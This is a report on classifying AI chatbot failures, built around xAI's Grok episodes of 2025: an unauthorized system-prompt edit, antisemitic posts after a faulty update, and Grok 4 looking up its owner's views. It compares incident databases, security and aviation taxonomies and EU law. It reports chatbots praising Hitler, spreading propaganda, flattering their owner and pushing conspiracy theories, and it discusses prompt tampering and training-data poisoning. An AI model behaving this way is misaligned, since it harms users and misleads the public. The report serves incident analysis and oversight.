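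That history explains the wording of the fields. Entity means whichever party "is presented as the main cause of the risk". Intent means whether the risk "is presented as occurring" as an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal. This wording suits a paper about a possible future danger, where the only thing to code is the author's view. When the same wording is applied to an incident, the code records what the sources blamed, even if they blamed the wrong thing.

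Neither record has an explanation of its codes, but the headlines of the attached news reports suggest one. Of the 22 headlines on the May record, ten mention an unauthorized change, a rogue employee or tampering. Of the 34 on the July record, about half have the chatbot as the subject, and it praises, spews or churns out something. Three more give Musk's claim that users had manipulated Grok. Only one, from the New York Times, gives xAI's account, and it mentions that Grok mirrored users' extremist views but not the instructions that xAI blamed.

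The difference probably comes from how quickly xAI explained each failure. In May the company blamed an unauthorized modification the day after the edit, while reporters were still writing about it. In July it took three days to publish the old instructions, and by then most outlets had covered the story. If the software relied on the attached reports, its codes summarize the press coverage fairly but are weak evidence about where the failures came from.

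The press coverage also contains mistakes. A CNN report on the May record attributes the phrase "rogue employee" to xAI, but the company's statement doesn't contain it.

The software may also be unreliable. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2026) developed and tested a separate scheme for security incidents. Different human coders picked out similar topics, but automatic tagging with a language model such as ChatGPT was of limited use. The researchers didn't test MIT's scheme, which has far fewer categories and may be easier for software to apply.

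### Better codes would not settle it

These fields are hard to fill in even for a careful person who accepts xAI's account. By that account, people wrote the old instructions and released the update that revived them in July, so Human fits better than AI. Nobody intended the result, so Unintentional is right.

The May edit is harder to code, because the definition of intent depends on whose goal the coder has in mind. Whoever changed the prompt presumably wanted Grok to give a certain answer about South Africa, but probably not to people asking about baseball. A coder who concentrated on the off-topic replies, which made the news, could reasonably choose Human and Unintentional, and the May record would then have the same codes as a corrected July record.

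| Episode | Codes in the database | Codes that fit xAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| May replies | Human, Intentional | Human, with either intent |
| July posts | AI, Unintentional | Human, Unintentional |
| Grok 4's searches for Musk's posts | No linked record | AI, Unintentional |

The July posts therefore have the codes that would fit Grok 4's searches. The database currently records a failure that xAI attributed to its own software update as if it had come from the model.

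Correcting the July codes would fix that, but they would still leave out a lot. The Human code covers both the operator and the users. If Musk was right that users had manipulated Grok into praising Hitler, the July codes would be Human and Intentional, the same as for an employee secretly editing a prompt. The records also have no field for whether anyone authorized a change, so they don't distinguish an approved instruction from a tampered one. Each record allows only one main cause, although the July posts may have depended on the old instructions, hostile threads and material from the model's training.

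### Is there a record for Grok 4?

The AI Incident Database's editors link each record to similar ones by hand. The May record links to the July posts and to a separate July incident, in which Grok 3 reportedly generated graphic threats against the Minnesota attorney Will Stancil. The record of the July posts links only to the May one. Neither links to a record of Grok 4's searches, though the database could still contain one.

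Grok's searches for Musk's opinions would not fit easily into the database, which, according to Sidhu and colleagues, defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Reporters found the searches strange or worrying, but it is hard to name anyone they harmed. An editor could argue that a chatbot with millions of users was slanting its answers, but that kind of harm is spread thinly over many people, and no single event shows it.

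If harm determines which failures get recorded, the database will be more likely to include a bot that suddenly turns abusive than one with a subtle bias. Either failure can come from training or from a prompt. But an operator can change a prompt for every user at once, sometimes with spectacular results, as in May. A mild trained bias might never produce a reply bad enough to report.

### The OECD's reasons

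The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that automatically collects and classifies news about AI incidents. Its definition of an incident covers harm from the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system, which gives a rough set of origins. An AI system writes the explanation of why each event counts as an incident, and the OECD warns readers not to report the content as its official view.

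The explanation in the OECD's *Grok AI chatbot spreads false white genocide claims and Holocaust denial* is that the chatbot "is malfunctioning" by repeatedly giving off-topic responses, and the summary also calls the episode a glitch. The OECD's *Grok AI Spreads Politically Biased and Antisemitic Content After 'Improvements'* attributes the antisemitic statements to the chatbot's "use".

These labels are nearly the reverse of what xAI reported. According to the company, somebody deliberately inserted an instruction for the model in May. In July, a software update had an unplanned effect, which is much closer to the ordinary meaning of a malfunction.

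Each explanation seems to rest on a single news story. The May explanation mentions what "the article" covers, and the July one is word for word the explanation the monitor attached to an article from the newspaper *Israel Hayom*. Other articles in the July entry have different explanations: "malfunction or biased training" for one from Mediaite, "use and malfunction after an upgrade" for one from Gizmodo, and development and use for several others.

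The monitor's explanations vary among articles with the same headline, depending on which copy the software read. The entry lists Ha's TechCrunch article about the "Jewish executives" reply, and the same headline appears under other sites that seem to have republished it. The explanation is "development and use" for TechCrunch, "retraining and use" for Democratic Underground, and only "use" for RocketNews.

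The summaries also contain unestablished claims about cause. According to the July summary, Grok produced the content "after being retrained", but xAI stated that the cause was independent of the language model. The July entry combines the Hollywood reply of July 5 with the Hitler posts of July 8, although xAI's explanation covers only the Hitler posts. The May entry combines the "white genocide" replies with the Holocaust remark, and it is unknown whether they had the same cause.

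Researchers have reason to be wary of the monitor. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) excluded it partly because it collects incidents automatically. They used incidents from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, where people review the submissions.

### Where would a changed system prompt go?

Researchers have published more detailed schemes for causes than MIT's, but few of them have an obvious place for a changed system prompt.

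*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) describes the AI Incident Database's own scheme for classifying technical causes. The scheme covers what a system was for, how it was built and what went wrong technically, with causes such as "concept drift" and "distributional bias". Annotators mark each label as "known" if they are nearly certain and "potential" if they are only fairly confident. They also link it to supporting passages and explain their reasoning. This would suit the Grok cases well, because an annotator could mark a cause as potential and cite xAI's statement as the basis.

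The scheme has no fixed list of causes, so an annotator could add "changed system prompt". But the recommended procedure could lead them to a different cause. An annotator starts with the system's goal, looks up earlier incidents with the same goal, and uses their methods and causes to help infer what went wrong in the new one. For the July posts, that means looking at earlier chatbots that insulted people. Ezell and colleagues mention one, the Korean chatbot Luda, which made offensive remarks about minority groups. Its cause was coded as distributional bias, a problem with a model's training data.

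An annotator who followed the precedent would trace Grok's posts to training data, and might be partly right. But they would miss the role of Grok's instructions, because nothing in the earlier case points to them. Using precedents is sensible when outsiders know little about a system, but it works badly when the kind of cause is new or companies haven't disclosed it before.

In Li and colleagues' study, two coders read 499 reported incidents involving generative AI and assigned each one up to two harms and as many "failure modes" as applied. They practiced on a tenth of the data, coded the rest separately, and settled their disagreements by discussion. To frame the work, Li and colleagues asked whether the closest source of harm was human or technical, intentional or not, and before or after deployment. These are essentially MIT's questions, but the coders could also choose from 14 more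 specific failure modes.

None of the 14 causes is a bad instruction from the operator. The most common, with 198 occurrences, is malicious use, in which a bad actor uses the system to hurt others. Others include poor training data (25), hallucination (56) and failure of safety guardrails (13). The closest match for the May replies is "failure to comply with contextual norms" (36), which covers systems that produce gibberish or otherwise fail to meet users' expectations. That fits a reply about South Africa to a baseball question quite well, but it describes a symptom rather than a cause.

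A coder could attribute the July posts to poor training data, failed guardrails or "lack of robustness against adversarial prompting" (19), depending on whose explanation they believed. Li and colleagues submitted their paper 13 days after the May edit, so they are unlikely to have built the list of causes with Grok in mind. Their scheme lets a coder choose several causes, unlike MIT's entity field. For court filings that cited invented cases, for example, they coded both the chatbot's hallucination and the user's failure to check, because the harm depended on both.

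Ezell and colleagues have a category for system prompts, and they use the May edit as an example of how a prompt can "inadvertently encourage undesirable behavior". Their detailed list has only two entries in that category, one for prompts that do this and one for prompts that leave out necessary information. The edit fits the first entry if the undesirable behavior is the off-topic replies, but not if it is Grok's position on South Africa, which the editor apparently wanted. The list has no entry for a prompt that deliberately encourages bad behavior, or for one that somebody changed without permission.

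The July posts fit the framework more easily. An annotator could choose "scaffolding does not function as intended" for the software that added the old block and the entry on inadvertent encouragement for the block itself, which would preserve most of xAI's account. Grok 4's searches would go in another part of the framework, for errors in how a system interprets a task. If Ringer was right that the model took "you" to mean the people who run xAI, "misinterpretation of user or developer intentions" would be a close match.

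But Ezell and colleagues wrote the framework for investigators who can see a company's logs, not for people who classify incidents from news stories. They conclude that public databases can't establish root causes in the necessary detail.

### The security view

The May and July episodes fall into different categories under the scheme that Bieringer and colleagues propose. They define an AI security incident as harm that results when something affects a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. An ethical incident, they argue, is fundamentally different because it has no attacker. The May edit arguably qualifies as a security incident, since somebody got around xAI's review and altered what the bot received. The July update had no attacker, and neither did Grok 4's searches, unless someone had interfered with the model.

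The scheme also records vulnerabilities separately from incidents and can link one vulnerability to several incidents. An investigator could therefore record the February and May 2025 edits to Grok's prompt as two incidents with a common weakness, inadequate control over such edits. A database that codes each event separately has no way to record this connection.

This approach may spread, because ETSI, a European standards body, based a reporting standard on the scheme. But the approach depends heavily on a fact that outsiders can't check. If a manager at xAI had quietly approved the May edit, there would have been no attacker and so no security incident.

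### Harm scales, forms and laws

Some schemes focus on harm and cover little about causes. The harm framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which the AI Incident Database also hosts, separates tangible from intangible harm, and harm that has happened from harm that still might. Pittaras and McGregor write that CSET's scheme also includes a limited set of causes, such as robustness failure, but is meant for broad descriptions, not technical diagnosis.

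Forms that companies fill in can collect more about causes, because the company has the facts. Sidhu and colleagues compare several such forms. The European Commission's draft form has the open questions "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?", and leaves the definitive cause for a final report. xAI could have answered both questions with its July explanation. The OECD has proposed a form with much more structure than its monitor. It covers whether the system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, whether there was human error or intentional misuse, and whether the failure lay in the data, the model or the wider system.

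The template that Sidhu and colleagues propose has checkboxes for data, model and system issues, deployment context, user behavior, organizational context and gaps in governance. Reporters can tick more than one, or choose Unknown. An evaded review could go under organizational context. The template has no box for the system prompt, so a changed prompt could go under system issue or deployment context, and two companies with the same problem might tick different boxes.

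California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, includes unauthorized modification of a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury in its definition of a "critical safety incident". The May edit would fall outside that definition because it changed a prompt, not the weights, and nobody has linked it to an injury. New York has adopted the same definition.

### How many records have a cause at all

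A category is useful only if someone applies it. Sidhu and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database hosts the CSET scheme, the technical scheme and the MIT schemes, but that none of them covers the whole database. The two Grok records have only the MIT codes.

By November 2022, Pittaras and McGregor had applied their technical scheme to 41 incidents, or 12.4 percent of the database. Slightly more than half of the labels were marked "potential" rather than "known". Those labels include ones for a system's purpose, which is usually obvious, so the uncertainty about causes alone was probably greater. Annotating incidents requires expert labor, and the database has since more than quadrupled, to over 1,500 entries in July 2026 by Bieringer and colleagues' count.

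The database deliberately hosts several classification schemes. Sidhu and colleagues trace this to its founders' view that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. They think multiple schemes can be useful because each covers a different aspect of an incident. But counting persona failures by origin requires one scheme applied to every record, and the only codes on both Grok records were assigned by software.

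### When two failures count as one

Recording an event in the AI Incident Database involves a judgment about its cause even before anyone assigns codes. The database files an event as a "variant" of an existing incident if the two share the same causes, harms and AI system, and as a separate incident otherwise. Variants, unlike other incidents, don't need outside press coverage.

Under this rule, the May and July episodes would need separate records whatever their causes, because their harms differ. The cause matters when the harms are similar. For example, a user might have a screenshot of another antisemitic reply that Grok posted on the night of July 7, after the update went live. If the old instructions caused that reply, it is a variant of the July record, and the user can submit it without a news report. Ha's example from July 5 involves the same bot and a similar harm but predates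 the update, so it needs its own record if it had a different cause.

The user can't tell which case applies, and the cause code on the July record could lead an editor to the wrong answer. Suppose a later version of Grok starts praising Hitler because of something in its training. If the July record gives AI as the cause, the new episode looks like a repeat and belongs under that record. It counts as a new incident if the recorded cause is a software update. Because the July code is wrong, the database would not list the first clear case of the model failing by itself as a separate incident.

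The threats against Stancil raise the same difficulty. They have their own record, which makes sense if threatening a named person is a different harm from praising Hitler. But if the July update also caused them, one faulty release accounts for two records, and xAI's month would look worse counted by incidents than by causes. Sidhu and colleagues list whether a recurring failure is one incident or many as an open problem in the field.

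The database also suggests similar incidents by comparing text, and readers are asked to flag bad matches. For the July record, the first suggestion is Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot that posted racist and antisemitic content on Twitter in 2016. The symptoms are similar, but the match doesn't show whether the two bots failed for the same reason, which an editor would need to know to apply the variant rule.

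## Should the two kinds of failure share a category?

Operator-induced and emergent failures should share a category if the aim is to count how often chatbots mistreat people, but they need separate ones if the aim is to prevent the next failure, decide who is responsible or find out whether models are improving. Separating them reliably, however, requires accurate explanations of what caused each failure, and nearly all the explanations of the Grok episodes came from xAI.

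Few people have debated this question in print, so most of the arguments for either side had to be constructed. Arguments and replies below without a named author were written for this report.

### The case for one category

A person Grok insulted in July had the same experience whether the cause was old code or bad training. Casey Newton of Platformer took roughly this view in May 2025, when he discussed Grok's "white genocide" replies together with ChatGPT's period of flattery. He complained that companies keep changing their chatbots without users' knowledge or permission, a complaint that applies equally to a new prompt and a newly trained model.

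Foulds and colleagues also treat Grok's May and July episodes as one problem. They describe three common ways to align a model with its maker's intentions: filtering its training data, rewarding responses that people rank highly, and giving it a system prompt. In their view, the Grok incidents show that companies can deliberately abuse these techniques for propaganda. They suggest countering this with AI tools that warn readers about manipulative messages. Such a tool has to recognize a manipulative message but doesn't need to identify its origin.

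The EU AI Act also defines a "serious incident" by harm. Under this definition, which the European Commission reproduces, an AI system must have led directly or indirectly to one of several harms, such as a death or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The cause doesn't affect whether an event qualifies.

Failures that cause the same harm should share a harm category, which incident databases already have, but their causes can still be classified separately. A record could include both. Pooling the causes can also make an accident look deliberate. Foulds and colleagues presented the July incident as an example of deliberate abuse before xAI had explained it, even though they noticed that the new instructions didn't appear to ask for hate speech. If xAI's later account is right, nobody meant the old instructions to be in use.

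A more practical argument for one category is that the people who write incident records often don't know the cause, so with two categories they would have to guess. In July, many reporters blamed a different instruction before xAI gave its explanation, and even Neumann and colleagues, who specialize in system prompts, later confused the May and July causes.

But a coder who doesn't know the cause can record it as unknown and correct the entry later. If the two kinds of failure were merged because evidence arrives late, the database would have no place to record the cause once it was known. However, databases are short of people to make these corrections. The entries left as unknown wouldn't be a random sample, either. Reporters pressed xAI for answers because Grok is famous and Musk owns it. Few of them would do the same for a small retailer's chatbot, so a count by cause would mostly describe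 large companies.

The company's own interests are a further reason to distrust its explanations. According to The Decoder, xAI called July an isolated incident and blamed the prompt, not the underlying model. This explanation suits xAI because a prompt error ends once somebody corrects the text, and customers who rent the same model have no reason to worry. Blaming users is even more convenient. In November 2025, when Grok was praising Musk so extravagantly that it rated him a better movie star than Tom Cruise, Musk blamed "adversarial prompting". According to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*, he didn't explain how seemingly straightforward questions could be adversarial. If coders copy such explanations into a cause field, companies are in effect classifying their own failures.

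However, companies don't always choose the convenient explanation. xAI blamed the model's reasoning for Grok 4's searches, and OpenAI blamed its own training for ChatGPT's flattery. A coder can also record who made a claim without endorsing it. And in a pooled category, a developer with unstable models could hide its failures among those caused by other firms' careless edits.

The most theoretical argument is that an instruction works only through the dispositions of the model that receives it. The same system prompt can be harmless with one model and harmful with another, so asking whether the prompt or the model caused a failure may be the wrong question. The two could also become harder to separate. Neumann and colleagues describe a proposal called system prompt learning, in which a model reviews its own performance and writes new instructions for itself. A persona failure caused by one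 of those instructions would come from a prompt that no operator wrote. Incident schemes can become outdated as AI methods change, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem. They note that a scheme based on the methods in use before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other".

Investigators can still record what changed before a failure, even if the model's dispositions also contributed to it. By xAI's account, the July 7 update changed the software around Grok but not the model. This approach doesn't work when several things change together, as in OpenAI's April update, or when nothing has changed and a user has found an old weakness. Those cases justify a category for mixed or unclear causes, but not dropping the distinction in clear cases.

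### The case for separate categories

The two kinds of failure need different lasting remedies. An operator needs change control to prevent bad instructions, meaning rules about who may edit a prompt, who must approve the edit and how to reverse it. Correcting a bad disposition requires the developer to use better tests, different training data or rewards, and perhaps a new model. xAI's responses roughly followed this division. It promised stricter review after the May edit. After the July posts, it removed the old code and "refactored the entire system", according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. Refactoring means reorganizing software without changing its purpose. Neither measure would have stopped Grok 4 from looking up its owner's opinions, which xAI promised to address by fixing the model.

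The difference is less clear in practice, because companies usually edit the prompt first whatever the cause, as xAI did with Grok 4. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a paper on auditing language models for ideological bias, includes a version of Grok 4's prompt with some of the patches. In one, xAI tells the model to trust its own sense of who it is over any outside description, including when a search turns up material about Grok. xAI also tells it to reject outright any inappropriate or vulgar earlier posts by Grok that it finds. These lines make little sense to a reader who doesn't know about the "MechaHitler" meme. Newton cites a review by Drew Breunig that found many "hotfixes" in the 17,000-word system prompt for Anthropic's Claude, short passages inserted to deal with problems discovered after release.

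Such a patch leaves the disposition in place and creates a new way to fail. Suppose a software update accidentally dropped the lines that discourage Grok 4 from consulting Musk's views, much as the July update accidentally added lines. If the searches started again, the trigger would be a configuration error, but the behavior would still come from the model. xAI could restore the lines in minutes, but it would need to retrain the model to stop relying on them. The record of the first failure would be much more useful to engineers if it listed the model as the origin, because they would then know what behavior the missing lines had been suppressing.

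A quick patch can also destroy evidence. Under the European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents, companies must inform the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The guidance covers high-risk systems, a legal class that probably doesn't include a chatbot bantering on social media, but the concern is still reasonable. Instead of leaving a bot online while it praises Hitler, an operator can switch it off and keep a copy of everything the model was receiving.

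Origin also affects what we can infer from a failure about future behavior. A business considering building a product on Grok would have learned little from the May episode about how the model behaves without that instruction. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* describes a more extreme example. Grok's website exposed the prompts for several optional characters, including one that xAI had explicitly instructed to convince users of conspiracy theories, such as the idea that "a secret global cabal" controls the world. That character is following instructions when it talks about cabals, but an ordinary assistant that started doing so would be a much bigger problem for its developer, and a pooled count would hide the difference.

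Following instructions is also a disposition, however, and it might worry the business, because a model that accepts a bad instruction from its maker may also accept one from a customer's employee. The May instruction was probably explicit, while the July ones left much more to the model. The argument about prediction therefore applies well to the May incident and poorly to the July one, although the proposed division would put both in the same class.

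Finally, tampering by an insider is a security breach as well as a persona failure, and it calls for investigating who had access. A separate category might also expose a gap in the law. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to secure the model and its physical infrastructure, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, but a system prompt is arguably part of neither. California's law has a similar gap because its tampering provision mentions only a model's weights.

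But this argument supports a category for tampering, not one for all operator-induced failures. As far as is known, nobody broke into anything in July. An insider could also tamper with training, for example by adding a few hundred poisoned examples to the data. The resulting failure would be a security breach, but it would also be emergent, since it didn't come from an instruction. Sorting failures by whether they involve a security breach therefore doesn't separate those caused by instructions from those that arise in the model.

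### Is "operator-induced" one class?

The label covers deliberate, tampered and accidental configurations, and a safeguard against one of them may do nothing about the others.

| Configuration | Safeguard that could work | Safeguard that would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | Publishing the prompt and letting outsiders test its effects | Access controls, because the editor had permission |
| Tampered | Access controls, and an alert when the live prompt differs from the approved one | Testing the approved prompt before release |
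| Accidental | Deleting retired instructions, and testing the model's full input after every software update | Review of prompt edits, because nobody edited the prompt |

xAI's experience in 2025 illustrates the last row. In May it promised that employees would no longer be able to change the prompt without review. Even if xAI kept that promise perfectly, it wouldn't have prevented the July posts, because the old instructions came back through a change to other software.

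Deliberate configurations are the hardest to handle, because operators often have legitimate reasons to change a chatbot's character. Neumann and colleagues describe how Anthropic changed Claude's prompt within months, from allowing creative writing with sexual or violent themes under certain conditions to ruling out graphic content of either kind. This is a policy change, not a persona failure. xAI's conspiracy theorist isn't obviously a persona failure either if users choose it knowingly, but it would be one if the same instruction controlled the @grok account, which xAI presents as truth-seeking. A deliberate configuration therefore counts as a failure only if it conflicts with what the operator has told the public, and neither access controls nor release tests check for that.

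The operator can stop any of the three kinds of operator-induced failure by restoring an earlier prompt or removing the added text, which is faster than replacing the model. The class is therefore useful for emergency response but poorly suited to designing future safeguards. Monitoring a chatbot's replies would help with all three kinds, but it would also help with emergent failures, so it doesn't make the three a distinct class.

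Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether incident categories can avoid overlaps and gaps without becoming too coarse to be informative. Dividing the label further, however, would leave very few cases in each category. With four classes, Grok's three episodes of 2025 would each fall into a different one. Coders would also struggle to tell a deliberate change from tampering without knowing who had approved it. Sidhu and colleagues list approval pathways and records of changes after release among the information that companies should preserve for investigators, but the public rarely sees either.

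### What each method does to the totals

In a hypothetical example, a database counts 16 persona failures across all chatbots in the first year and 26 in the second, an increase of more than 60 percent. This could happen because operators became careless while the models stayed the same, or because the models got worse while operators were as careful as before.

| Invented counts, year 1 → year 2 | Configuration | Model | Total |
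|---|---|---|---|
| Operators get careless, true origins | 6 → 16 | 10 → 10 | 16 → 26 |
| Models get worse, true origins | 6 → 6 | 10 → 20 | 16 → 26 |
| Models get worse, but companies call every failure a prompt error | 16 → 26 | 0 → 0 | 16 → 26 |
| Models get worse, and companies relabel half of the model failures in year 1 and three-quarters in year 2 | 11 → 21 | 5 → 5 | 16 → 26 |

In the first history, there are 10 model failures in both years, and the whole increase comes from configuration. Someone who saw only the pooled total might wrongly conclude that models had deteriorated. A regulator might then demand more tests of new models, which would do nothing about careless prompt edits.

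Separate totals show which kind of failure is increasing if the labels are accurate. If companies label every failure a prompt error, separate totals are more misleading than a pooled one. For example, if model failures doubled from 10 to 20 in a year, the database would list none in either year and attribute the whole increase to operators. Readers of a pooled total would at least know that the cause was uncertain.

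Moderate dishonesty is less damaging if its rate stays constant. Suppose companies relabel half of the model failures in both years. The database then lists 5 in the first year and 10 in the second, so the level is wrong but the doubling is still visible. In the last row of the table, companies relabel a larger share in the second year, and the recorded number stays at 5. Trend figures could therefore be reliable despite some bad explanations, but not if companies change how often they give them. They plausibly would, because companies learn from one another which excuses the public accepts.

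There is no evidence that companies already call every failure a prompt error. xAI blamed instructions for two of the three Grok episodes and the model for the other, and three episodes at one company can't show a trend. The invented totals also aren't adjusted for the number of chatbots in use. If that number doubled between the two years, a rise from 16 failures to 26 would be a drop in the failure rate, however the failures were categorized.

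### Who is responsible?

xAI trained the model behind Grok, wrote its prompt and ran the software connecting the two, so it was responsible for Grok's failures whatever their origin. Classifying the failures by origin could only shift blame within the company, toward the people who trained the model, the people who configured the bot or, in May, one unnamed person.

That last move may matter little in EU law. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that employees who act under a company's instructions and control are not themselves deployers, and that the company remains the deployer even when contractors help run the system. That explanation doesn't cover an employee who evades the company's review, since that employee is not following its instructions. But it would be strange if a company could escape its duties by losing control of its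 staff.

The classification matters much more when different companies supply the model and the prompt. For example, a travel agency might rent a model from an AI laboratory and instruct it to be blunt and funny, and the bot might then mock customers' nationalities. If a database files this as operator-induced, it looks like the agency's fault, while filing it as emergent makes it look like the laboratory's. Each firm would prefer the label that makes the other look responsible, but both may deserve some of the blame.

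The disagreement between the laboratory and the agency could produce better evidence than xAI ever published, because each side has an incentive to prove the other wrong in public, and nobody at xAI had a similar incentive to do that to a colleague. The laboratory could change the prompt by showing that its other customers use the same model without trouble. The agency could change the model by running its prompt on a competitor's and publishing the results. Together, the two tests come close to the comparison that a good investigation needs.

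The EU AI Act doesn't divide duties neatly between the people who write prompts and the people who train models. A firm can be a provider without developing anything itself, if it commissions a system and offers it under its own name. Under the Act, a "downstream provider" is a firm that builds a system around a model, whether the model is its own or another company's. The travel agency would probably be a downstream provider if it built its bot on the rented model. It would be only a deployer if it bought a finished bot and used it, even if it adjusted some instructions.

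The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions for use, monitor the system and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If they identify a serious incident, they must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The draft guidance interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours, according to Taylor Wessing. These rules would help investigators establish a failure's origin, because they preserve evidence and alert the company that knows the system best. But they don't take effect until December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, and most chatbots probably fall outside them.

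Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer also becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A substantial modification is, roughly, one that the original assessment didn't plan for and that affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. Rewriting a system prompt might qualify. If so, the firm that rewrote it would take over the provider's duties for the whole system, including the parts it didn't make.

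In exchange, the original provider must tell the new one about "known limitations and failure modes" and give it technical access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. This division is sensible for failures that need both a prompt and a susceptible model, because the firm that changes the instructions takes responsibility for the result but is entitled to learn the model's weaknesses from the firm that knows them.

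The Act contains much less about the persona of an ordinary chatbot. Since August 2, 2026, providers have had to ensure that people know they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious, but that rule doesn't require the AI to keep the character its maker advertised.

Who built the chatbot also affects who supervises it. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, the Commission's AI Office has exclusive powers over AI systems built on a model from the same provider. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75 AI Act*, the rule also covers providers in the same corporate group, with exceptions for some products and for uses such as law enforcement. Grok fits this description, so one regulator could examine both its prompt and its training.

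A national authority would normally oversee the travel agency's bot, unless the bot was part of a very large online platform or search engine, while the European Commission enforces the rules on the rented model. The agency could complain to the Commission that the laboratory had broken those rules, for instance by withholding information it owed to firms building on its model. If the bot started insulting customers, the national authority would have to judge whether the prompt or the model was at fault before it knew which firm, and perhaps which regulator, could prevent a repeat.

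## What would a record that keeps symptom and origin apart look like?

People who record a chatbot failure usually know what the chatbot did long before anyone can establish why. A useful record therefore needs separate fields for the symptom and the origin, and must allow the origin to be left open. People who record computer security breaches and aircraft accidents have worked on this problem for longer, and their documentation shows where the separation works and where it fails.

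### Misuse and error in computer security

VERIS, short for Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing, is a framework that the American telecommunications company Verizon uses for its reports on security breaches. Verizon defines the "threat actor" as whoever is behind an event and the "threat action" as what they did. The actor doesn't have to be an attacker. One of Verizon's examples is an employee who leaves sensitive documents in a seat-back pocket. VERIS has separate fields for actors outside the organization, inside it, at partner firms and of unknown kind.

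VERIS's *Threat Actions* sorts actions into seven categories, and most incidents involve more than one. Three matter for Grok. Misuse means that someone the organization trusts uses their access in a way the organization didn't intend, with or without malice. Hacking means deliberately defeating a technical control to gain access without authorization or beyond what was authorized. Error covers what people do wrongly or by accident, such as misconfigurations and programming mistakes, but not a deliberate choice that "later proves to be unwise or inadequate".

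By xAI's account, the July update was an error by an insider. The May edit was misuse if the person already had permission to change prompts, and hacking if they got that access by breaking through a technical barrier. xAI's statement that someone had circumvented the code review fits either reading. Either way, the May edit would be classified separately from the July update, and nobody would need to know the editor's motive. The separation also appears in published statistics, since Verizon's 2026 breach report has separate chapters for errors and privilege misuse.

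VERIS works less well for the rest of the Grok material. The line xAI published on July 6 about politically incorrect claims was neither misuse nor error, because the company wanted it there. Grok 4's searches for its owner's opinions are even harder to classify, because VERIS assumes that someone or something caused the incident by acting on a system. VERIS counts "malfunctions" as errors, but a model that runs these searches is working as its training shaped it.

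VERIS also cannot record the order of events, though its maintainers are considering adding this in version 2.0, according to the project's notes on VERIS 1.3.2. Order matters for the July posts because somebody wrote the old instructions, xAI retired them, an update revived them, and users' threads started drawing out hate speech only after that.

### Occurrences and factors in aviation

Aviation has a common list of "occurrence categories" for accidents and incidents, such as a runway excursion, a bird strike or a loss of control in flight. The list is maintained by a joint team from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a group of government officials and industry leaders. Under CAST/ICAO's *Aviation Occurrence Categories* (2017), coders assign every category that applies. If an engine fails and the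 pilots then lose control, the record carries both codes.

ICAO's wider taxonomy has separate lists for occurrence categories, events, descriptive factors and explanatory factors. Explanatory factors include how people interact with hardware, software and one another. The *Aviation Coding Manual* (1998), from the US accident investigators at the NTSB, likewise has one set of codes for occurrences and another for causes and factors. ICAO's *ECCAIRS 2 Workshop* (2026), a set of training slides for an occurrence database, teaches coders to enter whatever led to a crash before the crash itself. If they don't know the root cause, they can enter an event called "Unknown" in its place, so the record describes the crash in full and shows that the cause is missing.

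CAST/ICAO has a separate code for security events, which covers hijacking, sabotage and interference with flight controls. Some organizations don't regard such events as accidents, but CAST/ICAO includes them "for prevention purposes only" because the consequences are similar. A chatbot database could treat the May edit the same way, with a security code next to the code for off-topic replies. People who don't consider tampering an AI failure could then leave it out of their counts.

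Some of the aviation list's occurrence categories, such as fuel problems, icing and component failures, are also causes, though. One rule lets a cause replace a symptom. If a broken component makes an aircraft uncontrollable, the coder records only the component failure. The coder also records loss of control if the aircraft was still controllable after the failure and the pilots then lost control. Anyone who counts losses of control by their code will therefore miss the aircraft that a broken component made uncontrollable. A chatbot record should always keep the symptom, whatever its origin.

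### A record built from existing parts

The record below is an illustration that no database uses, though most of its parts are borrowed. Like an aviation record, it allows several origins and keeps them separate from the symptom. Its field for who acted comes from VERIS. The possible origins are training, system prompt, retrieved content, user input and software fault.

Two further fields record whether anyone intended the change that set off the failure and, if so, whether that person had authority to make it. An intended and authorized change is a deliberate configuration, an intended but unauthorized one is tampering, and an unintended change to the prompt or software is an accident. The answers determine the label, so coders don't have to choose one.

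The last field lists one or more kinds of evidence for the origin. A company statement is the operator's own claim. A published artifact is something outsiders can inspect, such as the text of a prompt. Independent replication means that outsiders reproduced the cause and got the effect. A chatbot's explanation of its own behavior counts as none of these. The AI Incident Database's technical scheme has "known" and "potential" labels for the coder's confidence, but this field records the evidence for that confidence.

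The record would also distinguish "Not reported" from "Unknown". ICAO's slides recommend "Not reported" for a missing location, since "Unknown" literally means that nobody can establish it. The distinction suits chatbot incidents because the company often has the answer and hasn't disclosed it.

| Field | May edit | July posts | Grok 4's searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom | Off-topic replies about South Africa | Antisemitic replies and praise of Hitler | Searches for Musk's posts before giving an opinion |
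| Origin | System prompt | Software fault, system prompt, user input; training disputed | Training |
| Who acted | Not reported | xAI and users of X | Nobody identified |
| Change intended? | Yes | No | No |
| Change authorized? | No | Not applicable | Not applicable |
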